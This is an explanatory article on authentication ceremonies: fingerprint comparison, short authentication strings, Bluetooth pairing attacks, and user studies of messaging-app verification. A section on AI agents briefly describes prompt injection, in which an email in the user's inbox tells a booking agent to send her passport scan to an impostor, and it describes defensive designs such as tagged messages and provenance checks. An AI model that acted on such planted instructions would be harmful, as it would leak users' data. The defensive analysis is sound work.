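# Authentication ceremonies between people and AI agents, and why users skip them

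## What an authentication ceremony is and what it protects

An authentication ceremony is the set of steps, some of them done by people, that confirm who or what holds the key at the other end of a connection. Two friends perform one when they read a row of digits to each other over the phone before trusting a messaging app. A driver performs one when she checks that the number on her car's screen matches the number on her phone before pairing the two. Software now does nearly all the work of encryption automatically. The ceremony is the part that still needs people, and it exists because of a gap in how devices obtain each other's keys.

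Public-key cryptography gives each person a pair of linked numbers: a private key that stays on the owner's device and a public key that anyone can have. A sender who has Bob's public key can encrypt a message that only Bob's private key will open. Bob can also sign a message with his private key, and anyone who has his public key can verify the signature. This lets strangers communicate in secret without first meeting to agree on a password. But nothing in a public key shows that it belongs to Bob.

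### One exchange with a false key

*The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023), published by the messaging app Signal, describes how two phones agree on a secret. The protocol involves Alice, Bob and a server. Bob may be offline when Alice wants to write, so his phone uploads his public keys to the server in advance. These include a long-term identity key and several shorter-lived keys, most of which his phone signs with the identity key. Alice's phone downloads the keys, checks the signatures, and combines its own private keys with Bob's public ones to compute a secret. Bob's phone later does the corresponding calculation and arrives at the same secret. The server passes on only public keys and cannot work out the secret from them.

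Suppose an attacker controls the server. The attacker generates a new identity key, signs a fresh set of short-lived keys with it, and has the server send that bundle to Alice under Bob's name. Her phone checks the signatures and finds them valid, because the attacker made both the keys and the signatures. The check confirms only that the bundle is internally consistent, not that it came from Bob. Alice's phone then agrees on a secret with the attacker, who sets up a second secret with Bob while posing as Alice. When Alice asks Bob to meet at six, the attacker decrypts her message with the first secret, reads it, perhaps changes the time, re-encrypts it with the second secret and sends it to Bob.

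This is a man-in-the-middle attack. Every message is encrypted, which shuts out everyone except the attacker, who holds the other key. Dukhovni (2014) writes in *Opportunistic Security*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, that encryption counters passive attackers, who only record traffic, and authentication counters active ones, who insert themselves into it. Kret and Schmidt say of their own protocol that if Alice and Bob never authenticate each other, they have "no cryptographic guarantee as to who they are communicating with".

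### What a second channel adds

The attack leaves a mismatch between the two phones, because Alice's holds the attacker's key where Bob's should be. To detect it, Alice and Bob need an out-of-band channel, a second route that the attacker does not control, such as a meeting or a phone call. The channel can be slow because it has to carry only a key fingerprint, as Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) explain in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*. To make a fingerprint, software runs a key through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output of fixed size, and shortens the result to something a person can read. Signal and WhatsApp display 60 digits in twelve groups of five, with half the digits derived from Alice's identity key and half from Bob's.

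The fingerprint has so many digits because an attacker can keep generating keys until one produces Bob's fingerprint. Bob's half has 30 digits, which allows 10³⁰ possibilities, or about 2¹⁰⁰, too many to try. A near match takes less work. Each group of five digits that the attacker can get wrong without being noticed divides the work by 100,000, and Turner and colleagues estimate that matching all but one of Bob's six groups would take about 2⁸³ keys. The apps repeat the hash 5,200 times for each fingerprint, so this would require about 2⁹⁵ hash computations. The strength of a fingerprint therefore depends partly on how carefully people read it. Some protocols limit the attacker to a single guess, so they can use a short authentication string of a few digits or words.

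The second channel must also be truly separate from the one being checked. In Zoom's encrypted meetings, the host reads a security code aloud in the same meeting that participants want to check. *VOICE-ZEUS* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2023) showed in simulations that someone who had recorded the host reading the code in one meeting could rearrange the digits to produce a different meeting's code in the host's voice.

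According to Kret and Schmidt, once Alice and Bob have properly compared key fingerprints, a malicious server can no longer read their messages. It can still block them, and it can withhold the one-time keys that protect a conversation's first messages if Bob's longer-lived keys leak later. The comparison also doesn't prove that the person presenting a key owns it. Kret and Schmidt describe a third person, Charlie, who shows Alice Bob's fingerprint and passes it off as his own. The fingerprints match, so Alice believes she is writing to Charlie, but her message goes to Bob.

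### Trust on first use, and two kinds of error

Most software relies on trust on first use instead of waiting for users to complete a ceremony. It accepts the first key it receives, stores it, and warns the user only if a different key arrives later. An attacker who is present at the first contact can therefore get a false key stored as genuine without triggering the warning that a later attempt would cause. Dukhovni also points out that users can hardly tell routine key management from an attack. The same message appears whether a friend has a new phone or an impostor has taken the friend's place.

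SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers, usually works this way. On the first connection, it displays the server's fingerprint and leaves the user to check it. Turner and colleagues report that a researcher named Gutmann asked two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, whether anyone had ever checked a fingerprint. Staff could not recall or find a record of a single case. Memory is a crude measure, but forgetting is unlikely to explain this result across so many people.

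People who compare codes can mistake different codes for identical ones, a false acceptance that lets an attack through, or mistake identical codes for different ones, a false rejection that only wastes time. Because attacks are rare, nearly every comparison a person makes is between identical codes, so someone who answers "yes, they match" without looking will almost always be right. But that person is no better protected against an attack than someone who skipped the check.

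### People as part of the protocol

Kret and Schmidt place the methods for comparing fingerprints outside the scope of their specification. Network protocols usually specify only the messages between computers, and app designers decide what people do with the digits. In 2007 the security engineer Carl Ellison argued for a wider scope. He defined a ceremony as an extended network protocol in which people are nodes alongside the computers, and screens, conversations and objects that people hand to each other are communication links. "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony", he wrote in an abstract that Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) reproduces. He credited the word "ceremony" to Jesse Walker, a colleague at Intel.

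Ellison counts people as part of a ceremony, so he treats a failure caused by their behavior as a defect in the design. Suppose a protocol is sound as long as two people carefully compare 60 digits. If most people glance at the first ten and tap "OK", the ceremony fails even though the mathematical proof still holds. Engineers would similarly fault a protocol that worked only on networks that never lost a packet. A secure ceremony also has to withstand social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person. Ellison added that some secure protocols imply ceremonies that nobody can make secure.

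Engineers can write down every state of a computer but have no such description of a person. Ellison considered producing one the main work remaining, and wanted experimental psychologists or cognitive scientists to do it. A reader of the blog objected that this approach ignored the social setting of behaviour. The objection has some force, since insisting on checking a friend's key also tells the friend something.

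### Encrypted email in 1999

Eight years earlier, Whitten and Tygar (1999) had published a well-known experiment on the human node, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*. They studied PGP 5.0, an email encryption program whose interface was good by the standards of the time. They called security software usable if people reliably learn which security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using the program. They also described the "unmotivated user", an idea that recurs throughout the later research. People sit down to send email, and security is at best a secondary goal.

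The twelve participants in their laboratory test were all experienced with email, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign who had to send a secret itinerary to five team members in signed and encrypted email. To do this, they had to generate a key pair, publish the public key, and fetch the other people's public keys, typically from a key server, a public database where anyone can post a key under a name. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and an experimenter playing the team members answered their emails.

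Four of the twelve managed it. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the program had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted the message only with their own public keys, so the team could not read it.

Eight participants got the team's keys, all from the key server, and only three wondered aloud whether the keys could be trusted. One raised the worry in the last five minutes and got no further. Another became very distressed at not knowing and was stuck for her remaining ten minutes. The third noticed that all the other keys were signed with the campaign manager's key and took this as evidence that they were genuine. His reasoning was sensible, but it would not have stopped an attacker, because the manager's key came from the same server. Anyone able to plant false keys there could have planted a false manager's key and signed the rest with it, just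 as the attacker in Alice's case signs a whole false bundle. PGP displayed a validity rating for each key, but none of the three used it.

The study was small, with twelve participants and one program. All the keys were genuine, so it tested whether people would think to ask if a key was genuine, not whether they would catch a false one. If anything, the conditions were easier than daily life, because the instructions told participants to encrypt, while users normally have to think of it themselves. Sixteen years later, another team repeated the exercise with pairs of people and Mailvelope, a PGP tool that works inside webmail. Nine pairs failed, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of the nine got as far as exchanging public keys. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called," and a call would have been a good out-of-band channel.

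### Four questions about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as sending mail or making payments. Suppose Maya wants a travel company's agent to book her trips. It will pay with her card and read her mail to find dates and confirmations. Before she gives it access to either, she has to check that it is the right agent, which involves four separate questions.

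| Question | A good answer in Maya's case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which key is this? | The agent's signature verifies under the key that her phone has stored | Who holds the key |
| Who operates it? | A trustworthy record ties the key to the travel company | Whether the company runs the software it advertises |
| What software is running? | Signed evidence from the hardware identifies the program | What the program will do with her next request |
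| What may it do? | A signed grant covers flights and hotels up to a set sum | Whether a given booking is the one she wanted |

When Alice messages her friend Bob, the first two questions cover most of what matters, because she already knows him and is not giving him her bank card. With an agent, answering one question may not answer the others. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, and a shared key cannot show which agent is using it. For some purposes, though, a key is enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would have every action signed, so that an outsider could verify that someone authorised a wire transfer without settling whether "the same" AI agent persists from one moment to the next.

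Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. Existing systems can authenticate a running process, but the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so knowing what is running isn't enough for Maya to predict what it will do next.

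That puts more weight on the fourth question, which is what authority Maya delegates to the agent and within what limits. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn against inferring permission from identity, since an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular request. The products on sale mostly handle these matters separately. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), no known enterprise product combines in one credential an agent's key, proof of the hardware that holds it, and a signed mandate from the user.

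The agent must also check that its instructions come from Maya, because her inbox is full of text by other people. Surapani and colleagues use the example of an agent that opens a mailbox where the messages can carry hostile instructions. A stranger's email might tell the agent to forward Maya's passport scan to someone posing as a hotel. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each user has a secret key, and every genuine message carries a tag that only the key can produce. A gateway between the agent and its tools verifies the tag, and each action must then cite the user's latest verified message.

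The stranger's email has no such tag. But suppose the agent reads and acts on it while handling a real request from Maya. The agent can still cite her real message for that action, so a check only on who is giving orders would let it pass. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose that the system check two records before every action, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the text behind the action came from.

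## Device pairing, 2005 to 2011: short codes and the errors people make

A driver pairing her phone with her car usually compares six digits, a tenth the length of a Signal fingerprint. Six digits allow only a million codes, but that can be enough because the devices produce the code in a way that gives an attacker only one guess.

Cutting a fingerprint to six digits would not work, because an attacker's computer could find a matching key in about a million tries, in less than a minute. *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (Vaudenay, 2005) states that checking an ordinary hash safely requires people to compare about 160 bits, or sixteen short English words. The paper's protocol replaces the hash with a short authentication string.

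### One guess in a million

Suppose the phone has received a public key and needs to know whether it is really the car's. The protocol has four steps.

1. Commit. The car picks a random number, say 314159, and keeps it hidden. It sends the phone its public key and a commitment, a value that fixes the hidden number without disclosing it.
2. Exchange. The phone picks its own random number, say 271828, and sends it openly.
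3. Reveal. The car sends the data that opens the commitment. The phone checks that the commitment fits both the number and the key.
4. Compare. Each device adds the two numbers digit by digit, drops the carries, and displays the result, 585977. The driver checks that the screens agree.

Vaudenay's version combines bits instead of decimal digits, but the principle is the same.

A commitment fixes the car's hidden number without revealing it. The car can make one by running its public key, the number and 80 random bits through a hash function and sending the output. Nobody can work back from the output to the number, and the random bits stop an attacker from hashing all million candidates to see which one matches. The car can't switch to another number later, because it would have to find one that gives the same output.

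An attacker who sits between the two devices with a false key for the phone runs the protocol separately with each device, and succeeds only if both screens show the same code. If the attacker finishes with the car first, the car's code is fixed, and the attacker must then commit to a number with the phone before seeing the phone's number. The phone picks its number at random, so its code will match the car's one time in a million. If the attacker starts with the phone instead and learns its number early, the attacker must still guess which number to send the car to produce the right code, because the car's own number is still sealed.

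Vaudenay proved that no practical attacker with a single attempt can beat these odds by more than a negligible amount, provided the commitment scheme is sound. After a wrong guess, the two screens also show different codes, which the driver can see.

An older protocol, MANA I, uses no commitment. One device sends its key, and the user then copies a code of 16 to 20 bits that depends on the key to the other device. An attacker who can read this code and delay it has time to search for a false key that matches it. Vaudenay notes that MANA I is secure if nobody can delay the code, as in a face-to-face conversation. With the commitment, the code can be delayed safely, so people could even send it by voice mail or postcard.

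The odds apply to one run of the protocol, and an attacker who can start many runs gets many guesses. If one side runs it *a* times and the other *b* times, the attacker's chance of success against a *k*-bit code can rise to about *a* × *b* × 2⁻ᵏ. Vaudenay calculated that in a network of a million devices, each running the protocol a thousand times, a 50-bit code would keep the risk to any one user at about one in a thousand. For two devices limited to three attempts, about 15 bits, or five digits, would match the security of a bank card's four-digit PIN. Cryptographers still use this model. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025), presented at Asiacrypt, uses 20 bits as its example, which is almost exactly six digits.

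### Bluetooth's pairing modes

*Method Confusion Attack on Bluetooth Pairing* (von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to pair devices using the low-energy version of Bluetooth. In the current secure mode, the devices exchange public keys and then authenticate them.

Numeric comparison follows Vaudenay's pattern. One device commits to a random number, the other sends its own, and the first then reveals its number. Both devices compute six digits from the two numbers and the two public keys, and the user confirms on each device that the digits match.

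In passkey entry, one device displays a random six-digit passkey and the user types it into the other. The devices then check the passkey one bit at a time, over 20 rounds. In each round, each device commits to a value that depends on the bit, then opens the commitment for the other to check. An attacker who doesn't know the passkey has to guess each bit in turn, and a wrong guess ends the pairing, so the chance of guessing all 20 is again about one in a million. The passkey has to stay secret until the rounds begin, because someone who learns it before then can pass all of them. A comparison code doesn't have to be secret, because by the time it appears the attacker can no longer change anything that affects it.

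"Just Works" mode exchanges keys without authenticating them, so it does not protect against man-in-the-middle attacks. Devices can also authenticate keys over an out-of-band channel such as a QR code or a very short-range radio link.

The devices, rather than the user, normally select the mode. Before pairing, each device reports whether it has a display, a keyboard or buttons for yes and no, and whether it requires protection against an attacker in the middle. Two phones usually use numeric comparison. Headphones with neither a display nor a keyboard can use only Just Works, unless an out-of-band channel is available. Each device determines the mode separately and proceeds as if the other had reached the same result.

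### Trying the codes on people

By 2009 researchers had proposed about twenty ways of getting a short code from one device to another, including blinking lights, melodies and shaking two phones together. Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan had tested four of the simplest in 2007, with codes of four to eight digits. Users either compared two numbers and confirmed that they matched, selected the matching number from a list, copied a number from one device to the other, or made up a number and entered it into both. *A comparative study of secure device pairing methods* (Kumar, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) reports that selecting and copying were slow and error-prone. Making up a number was insecure because people are bad at choosing random numbers.

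Kumar and colleagues therefore left copying out of their own study, in which 20 people, mostly university students, tried 13 methods on a pair of Nokia phones. The software simulated attacks by showing codes that did not match. Number comparison was the fastest method, averaging 8.6 seconds for a successful pairing, but 10% of participants (about two people) accepted a code with a different first digit, and 5% (about one person) accepted one with a different middle digit. When participants compared two blinking lights, false acceptances reached 30%. Pressing a button in time with a blinking light produced no errors but took 49.5 seconds. Kumar and colleagues judged number comparison the best method overall.

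For the doctoral thesis *Usability and Security of Human-Interactive Security Protocols* (2011), Kainda recruited a more varied group of 30 people through an online advertisement. A quarter had only a high-school education, and some were over 65. Each participant tried 14 variants as part of a simulated payment between two phones, because people normally pair devices to do something else. To compare numbers, they looked at six digits on each phone and answered the question "Are they DIFFERENT?", wording that Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan had recommended.

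Participants accepted none of the 60 mismatched pairs of numbers, half of which differed in just one digit, and took six seconds on average. When the codes mixed letters with digits, one of 30 participants accepted two completely different codes, and three accepted codes that differed in one character. When participants had to pick a number from a list of four, three of 30 chose one even though the list contained only a similar number and not the right one.

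Kainda's error rate of zero looks much better than the 10% Kumar and colleagues found, but both samples are small. Finding no errors in 60 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

Errors with near matches also matter less for these codes than for a long fingerprint. A commitment prevents an attacker from searching for a near match, so the false code is effectively random. A random six-digit code differs from the genuine one in exactly one digit only 54 times in a million. Several digits are nearly always wrong, so anyone who looks should notice, and the larger danger is that people will not look.

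### Is copying safer than comparing?

Kumar and colleagues call someone who hurries through pairing to get to the real task a "rushing user". If users have to decide whether two codes match, a rushing user can press "accept" without reading either. Copying a code from one device to the other is a forced step, because the device checks the code and the connection fails without the right one.

Kainda recommended copying for this reason and ranked it first for security, with no failures, though that figure came from reasoning rather than observation. The phone compared the codes, so a person could let an attack through only if the typed digits matched by chance, and Kainda did not try to simulate this.

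*Pairing Devices for Social Interactions* (Uzun, Saxena and Kumar, 2011) reports a result that appears to contradict the recommendation. Twenty pairs of people, with a phone each, tried nine pairing methods. Copying a number had the highest rate of false acceptance, 17%, while comparing numbers had none.

The errors probably happened after the copying. One person read out a number and the other typed it into a second phone, which showed whether the codes matched. The first phone could not check this itself, so the second phone's owner had to tell the first person whether to accept or reject the connection. People who copied the code correctly could still mix up this last instruction, or accept out of habit.

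The 17% figure is also uncertain. Each pair had a 50% chance of facing an attack with any given method, so only about ten pairs would have faced one while copying, and 17% of ten is one or two pairs. The number comparison result comes from a similarly small group. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study also had to pass on a yes-or-no result in the same way after the button-pressing methods, and they made no such errors.

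| Study | Participants | Comparing numbers | Copying a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 20 people | 8.6 seconds; false acceptance up to 10%, depending on which digit differed | No trial |
| Kainda | 30 people | 6 seconds; no false acceptances | False acceptance ruled out by the method, apart from a lucky match |
| Uzun and colleagues | 20 pairs | 12.5 seconds; no false acceptances | 17 seconds; 17% false acceptance |

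The case for copying therefore holds only if both devices get the result without a person relaying it. Bluetooth's passkey entry meets this condition because each device checks the other in every round and either can stop the pairing. Even then, the advantage over comparing depends on the argument about users who rush. None of these experiments measured how often people skip a comparison when nobody is watching.

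In Uzun and colleagues' study, copying took an average of 4.5 seconds longer than comparing, although the uncertainty in the two averages is about as large as the difference. In Kainda's study, 30% of participants named number comparison as their preferred method and 13% named number copying, but they rated the two almost equally, at 6.3 and 6.1 on a scale of one to seven. Some liked copying because they could double-check what they had typed and were used to entering PINs. Others cared mainly about speed and effort.

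People misjudged which methods led them to make errors. The pairs in Uzun and colleagues' study rated copying as one of the methods least prone to error, although it had the worst record, so those who let an attack through apparently never knew. They thought listening to sentences spoken by the phones was error-prone, but nobody made a mistake with it. Several of Kainda's participants did not want a phone to read its code aloud in public in case someone overheard it and attacked the connection, although that fear is misplaced for a comparison code.

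### When each phone has its own owner

Most pairing methods assume one person is holding both devices. Uzun and colleagues asked pairs of participants whether they would hand over their phones for a moment to set up a connection. All five pairs of strangers refused, as did six of the ten pairs of acquaintances. Four of the five pairs of close friends had no privacy concerns. The people who refused worried about their data and the awkwardness of the situation.

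Most pairs read their numbers or phrases aloud and decided together whether they matched, which Uzun and colleagues thought might have reduced errors. They recommended comparing short phrases on the two screens, which took 11.4 seconds and produced no errors of either kind, while 10% of the pairs who saw matching numbers rejected them. By contrast, Uzun and colleagues reported that number comparison performed best in all earlier studies of one person with two devices, including another from 2009 that covered eleven methods. Their own study had so few pairs that the advantage of phrases may be due to chance.

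### Young participants and expected attacks

Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were young, educated and comfortable with technology. They argued that the public will do worse with any method these participants found hard, but that methods which suited them may not suit everyone. Kainda's results support this caution. Two-thirds of the participants over 45 had trouble photographing a barcode because they were not used to taking pictures with a phone. One participant with dyslexia found it hard to look back and forth between two numbers without swapping digits.

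The simulated attacks were also far more frequent than attacks in real use. Four of the five number comparisons in Kumar and colleagues' study contained a mismatch, as did two of the three in Kainda's, and Uzun and colleagues simulated an attack about half the time. Seeing mismatches every few minutes gives people a reason to keep looking, but a driver who pairs a phone with a car every few years will probably never see one. Kainda warned that people who expect matching codes get used to pressing "same". These experiments therefore measure how well people can compare codes when they try, and their error rates are likely to be lower than those in everyday life.

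### Method confusion

In 2021 von Tschirschnitz and colleagues published an attack that works even if the user copies every digit correctly. It works because numeric comparison and passkey entry both use six digits, and neither device checks which mode the other is using.

Suppose a man wants to pair his phone with a new watch. An attacker nearby advertises a device under the watch's name and can jam the watch's signal, so the phone connects to the attacker. The attacker also connects to the watch. The attacker runs numeric comparison with the watch, and both compute the same code, say 402716. The watch displays the code and prompts the man to confirm it. The attacker runs passkey entry with the phone, using 402716 as the passkey, and the phone prompts the man to enter the number shown on the watch. He types it in and presses "confirm" on the watch. Both devices are now securely paired with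 the attacker, who can read everything that passes between them.

The attack leaves the cryptography of each mode intact. Numeric comparison does not need to keep its code secret, but passkey entry does, and the attacker gets the user to type the comparison code into the device that expects a passkey. Having to type the number should stop a user from rushing through pairing, but here it completes the attack.

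Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues made the attack work on ordinary smartphones, a smartwatch and a banking device. They then tested it on 40 people. None noticed anything wrong, and 37 completed the pairing.

The only clue is that the instructions on one screen are to compare a number, while those on the other are to type it. The Bluetooth specification prescribes no wording to make this difference clear, and few users have reason to know that it matters. Designers should therefore label a comparison code with its purpose, for example, "Check that your phone shows this same number. Do not type it anywhere." Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues thought that an informed and careful user could spot the attack on some devices.

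But wording alone is a weak defence. In Kainda's payment experiment, three-quarters of the failures in copying a number came from people confusing the box for the six-digit code with the box for their four-digit payment PIN. The two screens had different instructions, but people saw a box and typed a number. It would be safer for the devices to detect that they are using different modes.

In a follow-up, *Rediscovering Method Confusion in Proposed Security Fixes for Bluetooth*, von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues (2025) found that recently proposed fixes were still open to new variants of the attack and had overlooked some of the ways an attacker can interfere. They argued that designers must also consider repeated pairing attempts and cases where only one of the two devices registers the pairing as successful.

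## Messaging apps, 2015 to 2017: a safety check that few people found

When two Bluetooth devices pair by comparing numbers, both wait until the user answers. Messaging apps instead made comparing keys optional, on a screen that users could ignore. They brought encryption to more than a billion people by requiring almost nothing of them.

### Encryption by default, checking by choice

In April 2016, WhatsApp finished adopting Signal's protocol for end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable even to the company that carries them. Viber added encryption the same month, and Facebook Messenger followed in October, but only in a separate "Secret Conversation" that users had to open. All three apps got keys from the company's server and relied on trust on first use. This design removed almost every task that Whitten and Tygar's participants had failed at. People rarely chose an app for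 its security. *Expert and Non-Expert Attitudes towards (Secure) Instant Messaging* (Das and Ion, 2016), based on a survey of 1,510 people and 31 interviews, points to peer influence instead.

The apps put the fingerprint comparison inside menus, where it was easy to miss, and each had a different name for the code. It was a safety number in Signal, a security code in WhatsApp, a secret identification key in Viber and a device key in Messenger. Apple's iMessage had no comparison screen. Groups took more work to verify, because the apps check one pair of people at a time, as *Sounds Good?* (2024) points out, and a group of ten contains 45 pairs.

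The apps also differed in what they did when a user got a new phone, and with it a new key. In an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Bob dropped his phone in a lake while a message from Alice was waiting on the server. With Signal, the message went undelivered, and Alice could choose whether to resend it to Bob's new key. With WhatsApp, Alice's phone encrypted the message with the new key and delivered it, and she was notified only if she had turned on key-change notifications.

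In January 2017 *The Guardian* called this behaviour a backdoor. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, replied in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (moxie0, 2017) that WhatsApp's server cannot detect which users compare codes or have notices on, so a company that swapped a key would risk exposure by any user who did either. If the notice held up messages, he added, the server could detect who had it on, and therefore whom it could attack without being noticed. On this argument, a few careful users protect everyone else, which works only if those users can carry out the check.

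### Twenty-eight students and a false key

Schröder, Huber and colleagues, in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), simulated a hacked Signal key server and watched how 28 computer science students in Vienna reacted. Each student chatted on an Android phone with "Bob", an experimenter in another room. Partway through, the researchers substituted their own key for Bob's. Messages stopped going through, and Signal displayed an error about Bob's new identity. The researchers asked the students to verify Bob and told them they could call him into the room. They had added that hint after a pilot in which none of the six participants, all from their own research groups, reached the verification screen.

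All 28 students noticed the error. Four pressed "Accept" without reading the text, and eight never reached the screen that displayed the keys. That screen showed Bob's key and the student's own as two long strings, with no instructions. "Ok, those are keys, but what am I gonna do with them?" one student asked. Thirteen called Bob into the room, and seven compared the keys correctly.

Two Signal users verifying each other had four strings and two QR codes to look at between them. In *Safety number updates*, Signal developer moxie0 (2016) writes that even after an explanation, it was often unclear which to compare with which. Signal replaced them with one number per conversation.

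Thirteen of the 21 students who failed believed that they had verified Bob. Six thought that accepting his new key was the verification. Four had met him or asked him questions, one took the presence of keys on the screen as proof, and one asked Bob whether he thought the chat was secure. Seven students compared the keys correctly and saw the mismatch that the attack caused, but only three of them suspected an attack of any kind. Three others thought the app had malfunctioned.

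The students knew more about computers than most people, and their instructions told them to verify, so an ordinary user would probably do worse. But the students struggled with an early version of the screen, and Bob was a stranger, so they couldn't use a familiar voice or a shared past to check who he was.

### Friends with a credit card number

Herzberg and Leibowitz tested WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and Signal in 2016 on 39 people from varied backgrounds. After a general explanation of end-to-end encryption, 13% completed the check, and about three quarters did after further instruction about authentication. In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues object that the study gives few details about those instructions. They designed their own experiment to test how much difference instruction makes, and recruited people who already knew each other.

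Thirty-six pairs of friends, mostly students, took part. The friends in each pair sat in separate rooms, and one had to get a credit card number from the other using WhatsApp, Viber and Messenger. The order of the apps varied. They had to make sure that they were really talking to their friend and that nobody else, such as the service provider, could read the messages. According to the instructions, the app should have ways to help them do this. They were also allowed to call each other or meet.

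Twelve pairs received only this general warning. Two of them found the check, and together they completed it in five of the group's 36 attempts (14%). One pair found Viber's option by chance during a call and then looked for the equivalent in the other apps. The other pair tapped an encryption notice that WhatsApp displayed after their first message.

The remaining 24 pairs first read six slides aloud. These explained that a hacker could intercept their traffic, that the apps assign each person a "key", and that both friends needed to see the same one. The slides did not show where to find the key. These pairs completed the check in 79% of attempts.

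| App | How the friends could compare keys | Pairs that did so | Pairs that used a safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viber | A code visible only during a call in the app | 23 of 24 (96%) | 23 |
| WhatsApp | One shared code, as digits or a QR code | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13 at most |
| Facebook Messenger | Two codes, one for each person | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 at most |

No one was in both groups, so earlier practice does not explain the jump. But within the second group, the experimenters prompted any pair that failed with its first app to look for a proper way to authenticate, which must have helped with the next two apps. Three of Messenger's nine failures came from software faults, and leaving those pairs out raises its success rate to 71%.

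Even with the slides, the successful pairs took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the check and another 7.8 to complete it. Few people would spend eleven minutes on this before sending a message, and the friends in the study already knew they were looking for a key.

### Sending the key through the channel under test

The last column of the table is lower for WhatsApp and Messenger because Vaziripour and colleagues counted any comparison as a success, no matter how the friends made it. Ten pairs using Messenger and seven using WhatsApp sent the key as text in the conversation they were trying to check. Others sent it by video or voice inside the app.

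Suppose an attacker sits between Alice and Bob. Alice's phone displays a number computed from her key and the attacker's, while Bob's displays a different number, computed from his key and the attacker's. Alice types her number into the chat. The attacker decrypts her message, replaces her number with the one on Bob's screen, which is easy to compute from the same two keys, and sends it on. Bob sees a match, so the check fails to reveal the attacker even though both friends followed the instructions on the slides.

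If only the safer routes count, success across the three apps falls from 79% to at most 61%. The setting raised even that figure, because eleven pairs using WhatsApp scanned a QR code in person, which was easy to arrange with a friend down the hall.

WhatsApp's verification screen had a button for sharing a screenshot, which encouraged some participants to send one to their partner. They expected the partner's phone to scan the QR code in the image, but the app could not do this. After a successful scan, a green tick appeared so briefly that many participants wondered whether they had verified anything. Some also mistook the ticks beside delivered messages for a sign of security.

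Viber left less room for error. Once users had found the option, a series of dialogs explained the step and started a call. The code appeared only during that call, so nobody could copy it into a message beforehand, and all 23 successful pairs read it aloud. But the button was labeled "Trust this contact", so people hesitated to press it before they had checked anything, and one man who pressed it by accident found no way to undo it.

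The size of Viber's advantage over WhatsApp is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The published probability of such a lead arising by chance is 0.8%, but that figure appears to count the two friends in each pair as separate results. Viber led by only four pairs, and if each pair counts as one result, a lead of that size would arise by chance at least one time in eight. The stronger evidence for Viber's design is that none of its users sent the key as text.

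A Viber call also passes through Viber, so it is not a fully separate channel. Vaziripour and colleagues still class it as secure, although they class sending the key by voice in the other two apps as less secure. The call offers protection because it is difficult to replace digits spoken in a friend's voice during a live conversation. The simulated attack on Zoom's spoken codes is a reason not to rely too heavily on that difficulty. Some pairs weakened the check further by having one person read the whole code while the other just said "yes", a reply that an attacker can pass on unchanged.

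### Voices, faces and memories

Nearly all of the twelve pairs who received only the general warning tried to authenticate their friend, using methods that work well in everyday life. One pair, for example, switched to Korean. Across the three apps, participants reported relying on shared knowledge 24 times, on seeing the friend on video 22 times and on recognising the friend's voice 19 times.

These methods catch someone impersonating Bob, but not a man in the middle who relays the real Bob's replies. When Alice asks what they ate on their last trip together, the attacker passes her question to Bob and his answer back to her. A video call relayed the same way carries Bob's real face and voice. Alice correctly concludes that Bob is at the other end, but she still doesn't know who else can read the conversation.

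Comparing keys has the opposite limitation, as Charlie's trick with Bob's fingerprint showed. Signal's help page *What is a safety number?* states that checking the number "does not verify anyone's identity". Two friends who recognise each other's voices on a call and read out the code check both the person and the key. The pairs in the first group who phoned each other therefore only had to read out the code to complete a sound check.

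Software can also use a shared memory to check the key. In *What's the deal with privacy apps?*, Assal, Hurtado and colleagues (2015) had 20 university students try ChatSecure, an encrypted chat app with three ways of checking a contact. In one, a friend asks a question, and the app compares the two people's answers in a calculation that also includes their keys. A man in the middle can't pass this check by relaying the answer, because the keys on the two sides differ. On this task 85% succeeded, compared with 30% who scanned a QR code without errors and 20% who found and correctly compared a fingerprint. The comparison favors the question method, since the experimenter set the question and participants only had to answer it. One participant typed the answer into the ordinary chat instead, where it gave no more protection than the questions that pairs in Vaziripour and colleagues' study asked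 each other.

### Not knowing of the attack, and not finding the check

One reason the ceremony fails is that users check the person instead of the key. This is easy to confuse with two other reasons, that users don't know about the attack and that the check is badly placed, but each needs a different remedy.

*Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 60 people in Britain. Only one, a self-described security expert, could explain what a verification fingerprint is for. Those who used Telegram thought it was the encryption key or the encrypted message. Most of the 60 also believed that a capable attacker could break any encryption, which would make a check seem pointless even to someone who knew about it.

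The slides in Vaziripour and colleagues' study did not fix this. When asked afterwards who else might read their messages, participants named the app's developer 19 times, people with access to the phone 18 times, "hackers" 17 times, governments eight times and service providers four times. Nobody explicitly described an attacker between sender and recipient. The friends compared keys in the laboratory because they were following instructions on the slides, which gives them little reason to do it again at home.

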